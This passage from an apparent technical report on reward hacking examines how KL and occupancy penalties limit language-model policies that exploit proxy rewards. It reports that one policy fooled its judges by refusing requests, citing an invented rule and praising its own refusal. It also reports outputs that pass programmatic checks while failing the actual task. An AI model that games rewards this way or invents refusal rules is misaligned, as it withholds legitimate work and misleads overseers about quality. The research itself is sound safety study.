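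In 2024, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one built on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. Pythia's scores on random text and Starling's on the Llama text looked roughly normally distributed. Starling's scores on random text had heavier tails than a normal distribution, but the researchers could not tell from their tests whether the scores were heavy-tailed in the sense of the theorems.

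Sampling rarely finds extreme rewards, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best sequence they found had a reward of only 2.24 and a log-probability of about −1,340 under the Llama model. A policy that produced it 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the reference but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. With the same KL divergence, a policy could instead restrict its output to the best two in a million of the reference's responses.

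Newer measurements mostly agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026), the top 20 percent of a newer reward model's scores on competition math fitted a normal tail in nine further examples. The rest of each distribution was skewed or had several peaks. Zhang and colleagues also say that open reward models often appear light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

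Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) found in *Best-of-Tails* that reward tails varied widely across 500 prompts. However, they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and used "heavy tail" to mean that many responses score close to the maximum, so their result is not evidence for or against the theorems here.

None of this rules out rare exploits. A pure power law would be easy to spot, since under the 1/t² tail the largest of 30,000 rewards would typically be around 200. But the sample would almost certainly not include an exploit that is separate from the ordinary scores and has a probability of one in 100 million. Gui and colleagues prove that the top fraction δ of scores has little effect on best-of-n until n approaches 1/δ, so good results at smaller n can't show that larger n is safe.

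Estimates of tail shape are also noisy. According to a formula in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026), an estimate from 100 extreme values has a standard error of about 0.1 when the true tail is exponential (a shape of 0). A mildly heavy tail with a shape of 0.1 would therefore be hard to distinguish from an exponential one.

### Whether training would find these policies

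The simplest remedy is to cap the reward. Any cap rules out unlimited gains, but a high one still allows large gains at a small KL divergence. If the designer in the 1/t² example caps rewards at 10,000, the policy can still gain about 10 in expected reward at a KL divergence of 0.0105 nats. With a cap of 100, the same gain takes about 0.6 nats if the policy makes only the capped rewards more likely.

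The cap must also apply to each reward separately. Kwa and colleagues point out that if a designer passes the average reward through a bounded function instead, a near-optimal policy can get almost the full score with almost no KL, and so almost no improvement in true reward. Capping also removes information when the stakes are extreme. A stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a huge one.

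Another objection is that training has to encounter extreme rewards before it can reinforce them. In the example, a run with a million samples has only a 1 percent chance of including a reward above 10,000. Any such reward would be thousands of times larger than a typical one, so a simple alert would catch it, which is a good reason to log the largest rewards during training. Inspecting the finished policy is less reliable, since someone who reads 50 responses has a 5 percent chance of seeing an extreme one. The objection would be weaker if a model could work out how its reward is calculated and produce an exploit that training had never rewarded.

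Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies. They expect that under a fixed KL penalty, proxy reward and KL would more likely grow together, which might let the true reward grow too. They think failure is more likely when designers fix KL itself. Once the proxy reward is large, a policy can raise it further by giving up some quality and using the KL this frees for more extreme exploits.

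They also produced the failure in a small experiment. They trained a one-billion-parameter model with a penalty that adjusted itself to keep KL near 0.5. They treated a reward model's score as the true reward and created the proxy reward by adding a heavy-tailed error that depended on how often a response contained the word "the." Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later the word dominated the responses, and the proxy reward passed one billion. The model could reach extreme rewards gradually, by adding the word a few more times, so the experiment doesn't show that training would find an exploit with nothing leading up to it.

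Zhang and colleagues made rewards heavy-tailed by raising their absolute value to the 6th, 8th or 10th power and keeping their sign, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. Under Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, it generally rose and then leveled off. All the penalties had the same weight (β = 1), but Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL, so some of the added stability may come from a stronger penalty rather than a differently shaped one.

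A second experiment left the reward model's scores unaltered but let the policy feed token sequences directly into it, including ones that made no sense as text. Training under a KL penalty produced reward scores with a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution, and the gold reward again rose before falling. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary responses may therefore look heavy-tailed on the responses that optimization finds.

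## Closeness in actions and closeness in outcomes over many steps

An agent that writes software or controls an insulin pump makes many choices in a row. Designers usually measure its distance from the reference by comparing the two policies' action probabilities in each state and averaging the result over the states the trained policy visits. A policy can stay very close to the reference by this measure and still produce very different outcomes.

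### How a 1 percent change adds up

Suppose an agent works for 100 steps and at each step might delete a file that it can't recover. The reference policy has a 0.1 percent chance of deleting the file at each step, and the trained policy has a 1.1 percent chance. At each step the policies are only 0.01 apart in total variation and 0.016 nats apart in KL. But over all 100 steps, the reference policy deletes the file in 9.5 percent of runs (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), and the trained policy deletes it in 67 percent (1 − 0.989¹⁰⁰). Averaged over the 100 steps, the file is missing 5 percent of the time under the reference policy and 39 percent under the trained policy.

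If two policies are 0.01 apart in total variation distance in every state, we can pair their random choices so that they take the same action 99 percent of the time. Their runs then have at least a 0.99¹⁰⁰ chance, or about 37 percent, of staying identical for 100 steps, so the probability of any outcome can differ by at most about 63 percentage points. Over 10 steps, the limit is about 10 points.

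Small changes add up like this only if their effects last. If the agent always restored the file on the next step, the file would be missing only about 1 percent of the time under the trained policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues give an example from a simulation of type 1 diabetes, where the proxy reward penalizes the cost of insulin. A policy trained on it tends to give slightly less insulin than the reference at each step. Its action probabilities stay close to the reference's, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

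### When the two distances agree

For a single response to a prompt, comparing two policies' actions gives the same result as comparing their occupancy measures under KL, chi-squared and every other divergence based on probability ratios. The occupancy measure of a prompt and response is the prompt's probability times the response's probability given that prompt. Both policies receive the same prompts, so the prompt's probability cancels from the ratio of their occupancy measures.

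A language model's response is also a sequence of tokens, and we can treat each token as an action. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the KL divergence between occupancy measures is then

KL(μ‖μ₀) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ · KL( π(·|sₜ) ‖ π₀(·|sₜ) ) ]

where μ and μ₀ are the occupancy measures of the trained policy π and the reference π₀, and the expectation is over runs of the trained policy. The right side is a sum over steps, not an average. With γ = 0.99, it is 100 times the discounted average. In the file example, the agent faces the choice about 61 times before it deletes the file or runs out of steps, so 0.016 nats per step becomes 1 nat per run.

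The proof relies on the fact that only one sequence of tokens leads to any given text. It also assumes that the environment has no randomness, but the same argument works for random environments if the state includes the full history, because the environment's probabilities are the same under both policies and cancel. When several histories lead to the same state, the KL between occupancy measures can be smaller than the sum, but never larger.

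### Why no action penalty works for every task

Theorem A.5 of the same paper covers nearly every penalty based on action probabilities. The penalty can use any f-divergence, a family that includes KL, chi-squared and total variation, averaged over the steps of a run. It can be any strictly increasing function of that average, provided it is zero when the average is zero. For each such penalty and each correlation r between 0 and 1, there is a task in which some policy beats the reference on the penalized proxy but has a lower true reward.

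The proof constructs a task with four states. The agent can never leave the first two, where the proxy and true rewards agree. The third state has a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of −1. From there the agent can move permanently to the fourth, where the true reward is −1 and the proxy reward is 1. The reference policy makes this move with probability 1 − γ per step, and the other policy with twice that probability. The starting probabilities give the two rewards a correlation of exactly r.

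As γ approaches 1, both probabilities become tiny, so the action distributions become almost identical. But the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), grows at the same rate, which gives the agent time to make the move. This table shows what happens for r = 0.5:

| γ | Chance of moving per step | Proxy gain | True loss | Average action KL | Occupancy chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% → 2% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.00033 | 0.028 |
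| 0.999 | 0.1% → 0.2% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.000032 | 0.028 |
| 0.9999 | 0.01% → 0.02% | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.0000032 | 0.028 |

The average action KL falls by a factor of ten from each row to the next, while the loss stays the same. β would have to be about 250 in the first row and 2,600 in the second for the KL penalty to outweigh this policy's proxy gain. The chi-squared penalty from the correlation guarantee is about 0.14 in every row, more than the proxy gain.

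In this task, any gain in proxy reward comes with an equal loss of true reward. The policy that maximizes the penalized objective therefore also gets less true reward than the reference.

The order of choices matters here. The designer picks a penalty first, and the proof then finds a task long enough to defeat it. A designer who knows γ in advance can do better. The KL between occupancy measures is at most the average action KL divided by 1 − γ, so if the proxy's error lies in an interval of width B,

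hidden loss ≤ B · √( average action KL / (2(1 − γ)) )

An action-based limit can therefore bound the loss when the number of steps is known, but a task with ten times as many steps needs a limit ten times as tight to keep the same bound.

### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared action penalties with occupancy penalties in five environments where training on the proxy alone leads to reward hacking.

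| Environment | True reward | Proxy reward | Reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short average commute | Average speed of all cars | Imitates a model of human driving |
| Pandemic | Includes the political cost of decisions | Omits some of that cost | Imitates hand-written and real government strategies |
| Glucose | Low health risk for the patient | Gives priority to saving money on insulin | Imitates a standard insulin controller |
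| Language model | Score from a reward model with 8 billion parameters | Score from one with 70 million | 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on example responses |
| Tomato garden | Number of watered tomatoes | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler, where all tomatoes look watered | Trained on the true reward, with 10 percent random actions |

In large environments, nobody can calculate an occupancy measure exactly. The researchers instead trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell whether a state and action came from the trained policy or the reference. The ideal discriminator's output is

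d(s, a) = log( μ(s, a) / μ₀(s, a) )

which is enough to estimate both KL and chi-squared divergence. For the chi-squared version, the policy then trains on the reward

proxy(s, a) − ( λ / √χ² ) · exp( d(s, a) )

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Situations that the trained policy reaches much more often than the reference lose the most reward. Training alternates between updating the discriminator and updating the policy.

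They tried each type of penalty at seven or more strengths, with five random seeds per setting. The table gives the median true reward at the best strength, with traffic and glucose scores in thousands. Higher is better, so −47.6 beats −72.6.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomato garden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
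| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Action KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Action chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| State-action occupancy KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as action KL | 6.86 |
| State-action occupancy chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as action chi-squared | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run | 8.54 |

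In glucose monitoring, none of the 21 action-penalty settings beat the reference. The best occupancy penalty achieved 86 percent of the improvement from training on the true reward. Occupancy penalties helped much less in the pandemic simulation, where the best one, which counted only states, scored −10.24. But counting only states was less reliable, and in traffic the chi-squared version scored −2.18, barely better than the reference.

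For the language model, the best chi-squared penalty scored only slightly higher than the best KL penalty, but chi-squared beat the reference at five of nine penalty strengths, while KL did so at only two. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the chi-squared policy's responses won 52.8 percent of comparisons with the reference's in the median run. The KL policy's responses won 51.5 percent in the median run, but only 12 percent in one of its five runs.

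### What the experiments leave uncertain

The researchers used the true reward to choose the best penalty strength. A designer who has only the proxy can't do this. In glucose monitoring, the best strength for the chi-squared penalty on state-action occupancy was 0.01. At 0.0005 the true reward fell to −164.0, and at 0.05 it was −113.3, both well below the reference policy's −72.6.

The result at 0.05 is surprising. That strength equals the proxy's standard deviation under the reference, so the correlation guarantee implies that a policy that maximized the objective could not do worse than the reference. Probably either training didn't find that policy or the discriminator misjudged the distance.

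The discriminator was accurate in glucose monitoring, the one environment where the researchers compared its output with exact ratios. But training failed with numerical errors unless they capped the discriminator's contribution to the reward. They also dropped the most extreme 1 percent of values at each end when estimating chi-squared divergence. Both steps reduce the influence of very large ratios, which a chi-squared penalty is supposed to punish most. Making the cap ten times larger or smaller had little effect on the results.

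All five environments are simulations or small-scale tests. For the language model, the "true" reward is just a larger reward model. The researchers did not train on it directly because they found that a policy could hack it too.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the original method gives only a weak guarantee against the worst possible true reward. They calculate that worst case exactly. If P is the proxy gain divided by the proxy's standard deviation, then

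true gain / σ_true ≥ r · P − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − P²)

In the three-response example at β = 1, this bound guarantees a gain of 0.180, equal to the actual gain, whereas the earlier bound guaranteed 0.136. Both bounds are positive for the same policies, so the new one doesn't certify any additional policies as safe, but it is a better target for training. Across five environments, policies that Liu and colleagues trained to maximize it had better worst-case returns than those trained with the original method. Liu and colleagues stress that the method depends on accurate estimates of occupancy.

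### Language-model agents that use tools

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the difference between the two distances to matter once developers trained language models to use tools over many turns. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, later measured how far such training moves whole runs. They trained agents with a KL coefficient of 0.001 and tested them on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, with up to 50 turns per run.

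The trained agent's individual actions were still ordinary for the starting model, which gave them an average negative log-probability of 12.20, compared with 10.25 for its own actions. Over a whole successful run by the trained agent, however, the log-ratio of trained to starting probability reached about 228, so the trained agent was about 10⁹⁹ times as likely as the starting model to produce such a run. For the starting model's own successful runs, the log-ratio was 26.

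These figures don't isolate the effect of run length, because the log-ratio includes the agent's written reasoning and the per-action figures don't. The log-ratio isn't quite a KL divergence either, since it averages only over successful runs. Still, 228 nats is far beyond the range where the KL guarantees in this report are informative. A coefficient of 0.001 does little to prevent such distances, because with rewards between 0 and 1 it allows a KL of up to 1,000 nats, even if the penalty applies to the full sum over a run.

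Even after moving this far, the trained agents succeeded more often than the starting model when they had enough turns. On a coding task in which the agent could revise its program after each test, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 during training, while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained agents were better at recovering from errors, which helps only when an error is reversible. Zhu and colleagues did not test for reward hacking.

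Ren, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, prove a bound that shows how the risk grows with the number of turns. It starts from a predicted gain, calculated as if the new policy would meet the same situations as the old one. For an agent that takes n turns, the actual gain is at least

predicted gain − 2A · n(n − 1) · α²

where α is the largest total variation between the two policies' distributions over complete turns, and A is the most that one turn can change the expected return relative to the old policy's average. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, A is at most 1. With 50 turns and α = 0.01, the subtracted term can be as large as 0.49, about half the reward scale. With 100 turns it can be 1.98, so the bound guarantees nothing.

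Per-token limits have to be extremely tight to keep α small. A cap of δ nats on each token's KL allows up to Lδ nats over a turn of L tokens. To guarantee α ≤ 0.01 for turns of up to 1,000 tokens, the cap would have to be 0.0000002 nats.

These are worst-case figures, and an agent may correct its course. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied three models with 8 to 235 billion parameters. More than half of their failed runs contained a pivotal mistake, an action that moved the agent further from completing the task. These mistakes usually came early, and guiding the model for a few turns after the mistake could often make the run succeed.

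*Drift No More?* (2025) reports that KL per turn levels off in long conversations instead of growing steadily. It compares different models with GPT-4.1, not a trained model with its own starting point. Even if KL per turn is constant, total KL keeps growing with each turn. Llama 3.1 70B settled at about 15 nats per turn, which would total 150 nats over ten turns.

Adding up KL over the whole transcript solves the problem of counting steps, but it treats harmless changes in wording the same as harmful actions. A chi-squared penalty on transcripts is even more sensitive to wording, because 1 + χ² multiplies across independent choices. Suppose an agent changes only its phrasing, with a chi-squared of 0.01 for each of 1,000 independent tokens. Its total KL is about 5 nats, but its total chi-squared is about 21,000, so the correlation guarantee allows a very large loss even though only the phrasing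 has changed.

*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) trains agents on example runs with an occupancy constraint instead of an action constraint, to encourage them to return to familiar situations after a mistake. For reward hacking, a designer could compare how often two policies leave a database or file system in each condition, and ignore how they phrased their messages. The correlation guarantee still holds for this summary of outcomes if both rewards depend only on what the summary records. But the designer has to know which consequences matter. A summary that tracks only the database would miss an agent that raised its proxy reward by sending misleading emails.

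## What KL penalties have done in language-model training

To see what a KL penalty does in practice, researchers have to measure true reward throughout training, and human ratings are too expensive for that. So in 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, used a large reward model in place of human raters. Researchers still use this design.

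### Gold reward at increasing distance

The gold reward came from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, with either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward as the policy moved away from its starting point. They scaled the gold reward so that the starting policy averages 0 and one unit is one standard deviation of gold scores.

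One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge." The best of 100 was a sentence about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score (0.90 against 0.23) and a much lower gold score (−0.34 against 0.48). The best of 30,000 described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. Single prompts are erratic like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward is close to

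best-of-n: d · (a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b·log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy.

With best-of-n, gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to the starting policy's level at four times the peak's KL. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where its value is b·d, and falls back to the starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the reference, because its slope becomes infinite there.

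Larger proxies had a smaller b. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same for every proxy size, so the proxies differed mainly in b. If a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the peak gold reward from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 nats to about 20. More training data also improved the proxies, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the policy mattered less. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the smaller one, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL.

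Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, because independent, normally distributed errors in the proxy would not cause a decline. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improves the answer.

The reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold reward, and the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit. Policies with a small KL budget relied more on simple features such as length, which suggests that a tight limit can favor whichever feature is easiest to exploit. Correcting for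 length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but overoptimization continued and may have become worse.

### A penalty selects a point on the curve

None of the 2022 runs described so far used a KL penalty. In a separate set of runs, Gao and colleagues varied the penalty's weight, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2 billion parameters each. A penalized policy settled at some distance from the reference. Whatever the weight, its gold reward there matched that of an unpenalized policy passing through the same distance. The researchers compare the effect to early stopping.

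The penalty's weight therefore determines where training ends on a curve whose height depends on the proxy. If gold reward peaks at 1.36, a well-chosen weight can bring the policy to that peak but no higher. To choose the weight well, a designer needs some measurement of true reward, just as they would to decide when to stop training.

The formula for the penalty's ideal policy gives a reason to expect this. If an unpenalized training method changed probabilities over time at the rate derived earlier for k = 1/β, stopping it at any time k would give the same policy as training to completion with β = 1/k. Gradient training of a neural network only approximates this process, so the two policies may not match exactly.

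In the experiment, penalized policies had a higher proxy reward than unpenalized ones at the same KL, but no measurable advantage in gold reward. The penalty widened the gap between the two rewards, so the researchers left it out of their other runs. They warn that the result could be particularly sensitive to training settings.

Raising the curve takes a better proxy. One way to get one is to collect fresh comparisons during training and retrain the reward model. Suppose k rounds of retraining each cover a distance of d/k, with the same a and b in every round. If the distances add up, the total gold reward is

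d · (a − b·log d + b·log k)

which is b·d·log k more than a single run would achieve. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, splitting the run to the peak into four rounds would raise gold reward from 1.36 to 3.24. The researchers did not test this, and the formula must break down when rounds become very short.

### Penalties against language-model judges

Developers now often use a language model as a judge to score responses in training. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2022 design with such judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold standard was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, which scored responses from 0 to 9. They trained judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict its scores, then trained three chat models against these judges for up to 1,200 steps.

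Some of the judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against these judges eventually received the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, and all of these policies showed severe reward hacking under the gold standard. With larger judges, the gold-standard score generally peaked higher and declined later, as it had with larger reward models in 2022.

The researchers then tried KL penalty weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 with the largest of these judges and an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy. The policy hacked the judge in a similar way at every weight and with no penalty.

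This result comes from one judge and one policy, but it shows that weights in the usual range can be too weak to stop a policy before its true reward falls. A large enough weight would have stopped the hacking, if only by preventing the policy from changing. The training method, GRPO, also makes these weights hard to interpret because it divides the rewards for each prompt by their standard deviation. A weight of β therefore acts like β times that standard deviation on the judge's own scale. When a judge gives nearly identical scores to all the responses to a prompt, tiny differences in score can outweigh the penalty.

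A rising gold score can mean that a policy has learned to hack the gold standard as well as the judge it was trained against. Gold scores kept rising for policies trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, so these judges at first seemed to solve the problem of reward hacking. But when the researchers read the Llama policy's outputs, they found it was refusing requests, citing an invented rule against them, and adding a note that praised the refusal. This strategy fooled both gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, and GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline's about 90 percent of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark.

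Liu and colleagues trained these policies without a KL penalty, and they varied the penalty weight only with a judge that didn't reason. The starting model would presumably almost never write such a response, so a strong penalty might have prevented the strategy, though a weak one might only have delayed it.

### Where a penalty improved chat models

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) report more favorable results for KL penalties in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained four chat models against a standard reward model, with and without a penalty. They then had GPT-4 compare the resulting policies with ones trained against InfoRM, a reward model designed to ignore features irrelevant to people's preferences. The table shows how both versions did against the same InfoRM policies, counting a tie as half a win.

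| Starting model | Harmlessness, no penalty | Harmlessness, KL penalty | Helpfulness, no penalty | Helpfulness, KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22% | 47% | 28% | 23% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 48% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 18% | 54% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B | 19% | 51% | 40% | 25% |

The penalty more than doubled every model's score on prompts that test harmlessness. On prompts that test helpfulness, two models improved slightly and two got worse, Llama 3 by a large margin. These comparisons are indirect because GPT-4 did not compare the penalized and unpenalized policies with each other.

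The penalty was less useful with a better reward model. Miao and colleagues also added it when training policies against InfoRM, and compared those policies with another common opponent. For the first three models in the table, the penalty raised harmlessness scores by 6 to 9 points but lowered helpfulness scores by 11 to 20. A more accurate reward model leaves less hacking for the penalty to prevent, but the penalty still limits useful changes to the policy.

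The competing method in this second comparison penalized responses whose internal representations in the reward model were far from those of the starting model's responses, rather than comparing token probabilities. The researchers found that hacked responses stood out clearly by this measure. Under this penalty, a policy can change its wording freely as long as the reward model represents the result as similar.

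### When a program checks the response

A program can check whether a response contains exactly five numbers, but not whether it answers the question. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, give an example from DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its answer to a question was rated 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but was rated 2.00.

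Training on such checks encourages this behavior. In five model settings, the researchers used GRPO with a KL weight of 0.001 and rewarded only the constraints that a program could verify. The average share of test prompts whose constraints the models satisfied rose from 27 to 45 percent. Quality, as rated by another language model, fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.5 to 3.0.

The researchers then tried KL penalty weights from 0 to 0.05 on a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters. They compared the results with CALIF, their own method, which changes the reward.

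| Training | Constraints satisfied | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.2% | 3.98 |
| Verifier reward, KL weight 0.001 | 41.4% | 2.16 |
| Verifier reward, KL weight 0.05 | 23.0% | 3.98 |
| CALIF, KL weight 0.001 | 28.8% | 4.01 |

A KL penalty can prevent this kind of hacking, since a weight of 0.05 fully preserved quality. But that weight also eliminated 96 percent of the improvement in satisfying constraints.

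CALIF uses the same reference policy in another way. Before training, the researchers sample two responses to each prompt from the starting model, one with the constraints and one without. They then calculate each response's average log-probability per token, given the request without the constraints. During training, a response that satisfies at least one constraint gets a small bonus if its average lies between those two values, and no reward if its average is above both.

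CALIF's bonus probably works better than the KL penalty because the penalty compares the policy with the starting model's behavior on the full prompt, including the constraints. The starting model usually fails to satisfy the constraints, so the penalty discourages the policy both from ignoring the request and from learning to satisfy the constraints. CALIF's bonus depends only on whether the response is still a plausible answer to the request. At about the same quality, CALIF gained 6.6 percentage points in constraint satisfaction, compared with 0.8 for the strong KL penalty.

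The upper limit is necessary because the policy learned to repeat itself when the researchers simply rewarded responses for being likely under the starting model. Average length rose from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and quality fell to 1.91. A KL penalty also favors text that is likely under the reference, but it is less vulnerable to this problem because it penalizes a policy for concentrating on a few predictable responses.

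### Evidence from image generation

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on two proxies. One measured how accurately an image displayed the requested text, and the other checked for the right objects, colors and positions. A policy can satisfy either with a noisy, ugly image, so the researchers also measured diversity and used five quality scores that the policy did not train on. The table includes one of these, HPSv3, a model of human preferences.

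| Proxy | Training | Proxy score | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Starting model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Text | No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.4 |
| Text | KL weight 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Objects | Starting model | 0.63 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| Objects | No penalty | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.9 |
| Objects | KL weight 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.7 |

All five quality scores were above the starting model's on both tasks when the penalty was used, but nine of those ten scores were below it when the penalty was removed. The penalized policies kept 82 percent of the unpenalized gain in proxy score on the text task and 58 percent on the objects task. The penalty reduced the proxy gain much less here than in the instruction-following experiment, perhaps because an image generator can learn to display text correctly without changing much else about the picture.

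The table compares runs of equal length, 600 steps for text and 2,000 for objects. By the end, the unpenalized policy had probably moved much further from the starting model. An earlier checkpoint from the unpenalized run might have matched the penalized policy, as the 2022 results would predict, so the table doesn't show that the penalty was better than stopping early.

When the proxy measures something useful, the penalty can limit real improvement, as a counting test shows. The researchers trained the generator to draw between one and nine objects, then asked it to draw ten as well.

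| Training | Accuracy, 1–9 objects | Accuracy, 10 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28% | 1% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% |
| KL weight 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| KL weight 0.04 | 41% | 9% |

The smaller weight slowed learning on the trained numbers but barely affected the ability to draw ten objects. The larger weight removed most of that ability.

GARDO, the researchers' own method, penalizes only about 10 percent of images, those that the proxy ranks much higher than two other reward models do. It also updates the reference policy during training. On the text task, GARDO reached a proxy score of 0.92 after 600 steps, the same as without a penalty, with an HPSv3 score of 9.75. On the objects task, it reached a proxy score of 0.95, but its HPSv3 score of 9.27 was below the starting model's. The two other reward models are also among the five measures that He and colleagues describe as unseen,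 so good results on those two are weaker evidence for GARDO. This overlap does not affect the comparison of ordinary KL penalties.

### Why some developers leave the penalty out

KL penalties remain common in training on human preferences, but some developers reduce them to nearly zero or drop them, especially when a program can check the answers. Yoon and colleagues used a weight of 0.001, as did Zhu and colleagues for their tool-using agents. Liu and colleagues used no penalty by default for their chat models or their judges, which they trained by comparing predicted scores with the gold standard's. They found that adding a penalty did not improve performance in either case.

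Another reason to drop the penalty is that it limits exploration, which is why *Learning When to Think* sets it to zero. As He and colleagues explain, the reference is usually worse than the policy the designer hopes to reach, so being pulled toward it slows learning. As the policy improves and moves away from the reference, the penalty grows and can dominate the reward. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model during training.

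These arguments are strongest when the reward is accurate. If a program checks the final answer to a math problem, the policy has few ways to score well without solving it, and a penalty mostly hinders training. A program that checks only the format of an essay leaves much more room for hacking. Yoon and colleagues found signs of this in the publicly released OLMo 3 models, which were trained partly on tasks where a program checked whether they followed instructions. In all three pairs of models they compared, the model satisfied more constraints after reinforcement learning but gave lower-quality answers.

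### Measured distances and the theoretical limits

Most of these experiments used KL distances or penalty weights at which the KL bounds guarantee very little. The table applies two of those bounds to several distances. The third column shows the lowest probability an exploit can have under the reference and still become certain within that KL limit. The last column shows the largest possible hidden loss when the proxy's errors are sub-Gaussian with parameter σ.

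| KL | Where it arises | Exploit that could become certain | Hidden loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nats | Bound for errors in a fixed interval becomes empty | 1 in 7 | 2.0σ |
| 5.9 nats | Best of 1,000 | 1 in 370 | 3.4σ |
| 10 nats | Best of 60,000 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.5σ |
| 20 nats | Most that a GRPO weight of 0.1 can rule out | 1 in 490 million | 6.3σ |
| 228 nats | Successful runs of Zhu and colleagues' agents | 1 in 10⁹⁹ | 21σ |

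Reinforcement learning usually moves a policy further from the reference than best-of-n sampling does. Gao and colleagues found that it produced far more KL divergence for the same amount of optimization, and that without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

The figure of 20 nats for GRPO follows from the earlier rule that a penalty keeps KL below the range of the rewards divided by β. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, which is at most half their range. The resulting rewards can span 2 units or more, so the guarantee is no better than 2/β nats. That is 20 nats for the largest weight in the judge experiment (0.1), 40 nats for the weight that preserved quality in the instruction-following experiment (0.05), and 2,000 nats for the common weight of 0.001.

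So the penalty that preserved quality had a weaker guarantee than the strongest penalty that failed against the judge. The bounds describe the worst policy within a given distance, and training may end at a much better one. To know whether a particular penalty weight is safe, a designer has to test the resulting policy.

Measured KL values are hard to compare between methods. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can increase its KL through changes that affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward, while a small, targeted change can alter its behavior substantially. Best-of-n also limits how likely any output can become, to at most n times its probability under the reference policy. If an exploit has a reference probability of one in a million, a KL limit of 10 nats would allow a policy to produce it about 76 percent of the time, but best-of-60,000, which has the same KL, can produce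 it at most 6 percent of the time.

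## Trust regions, moving references and early stopping

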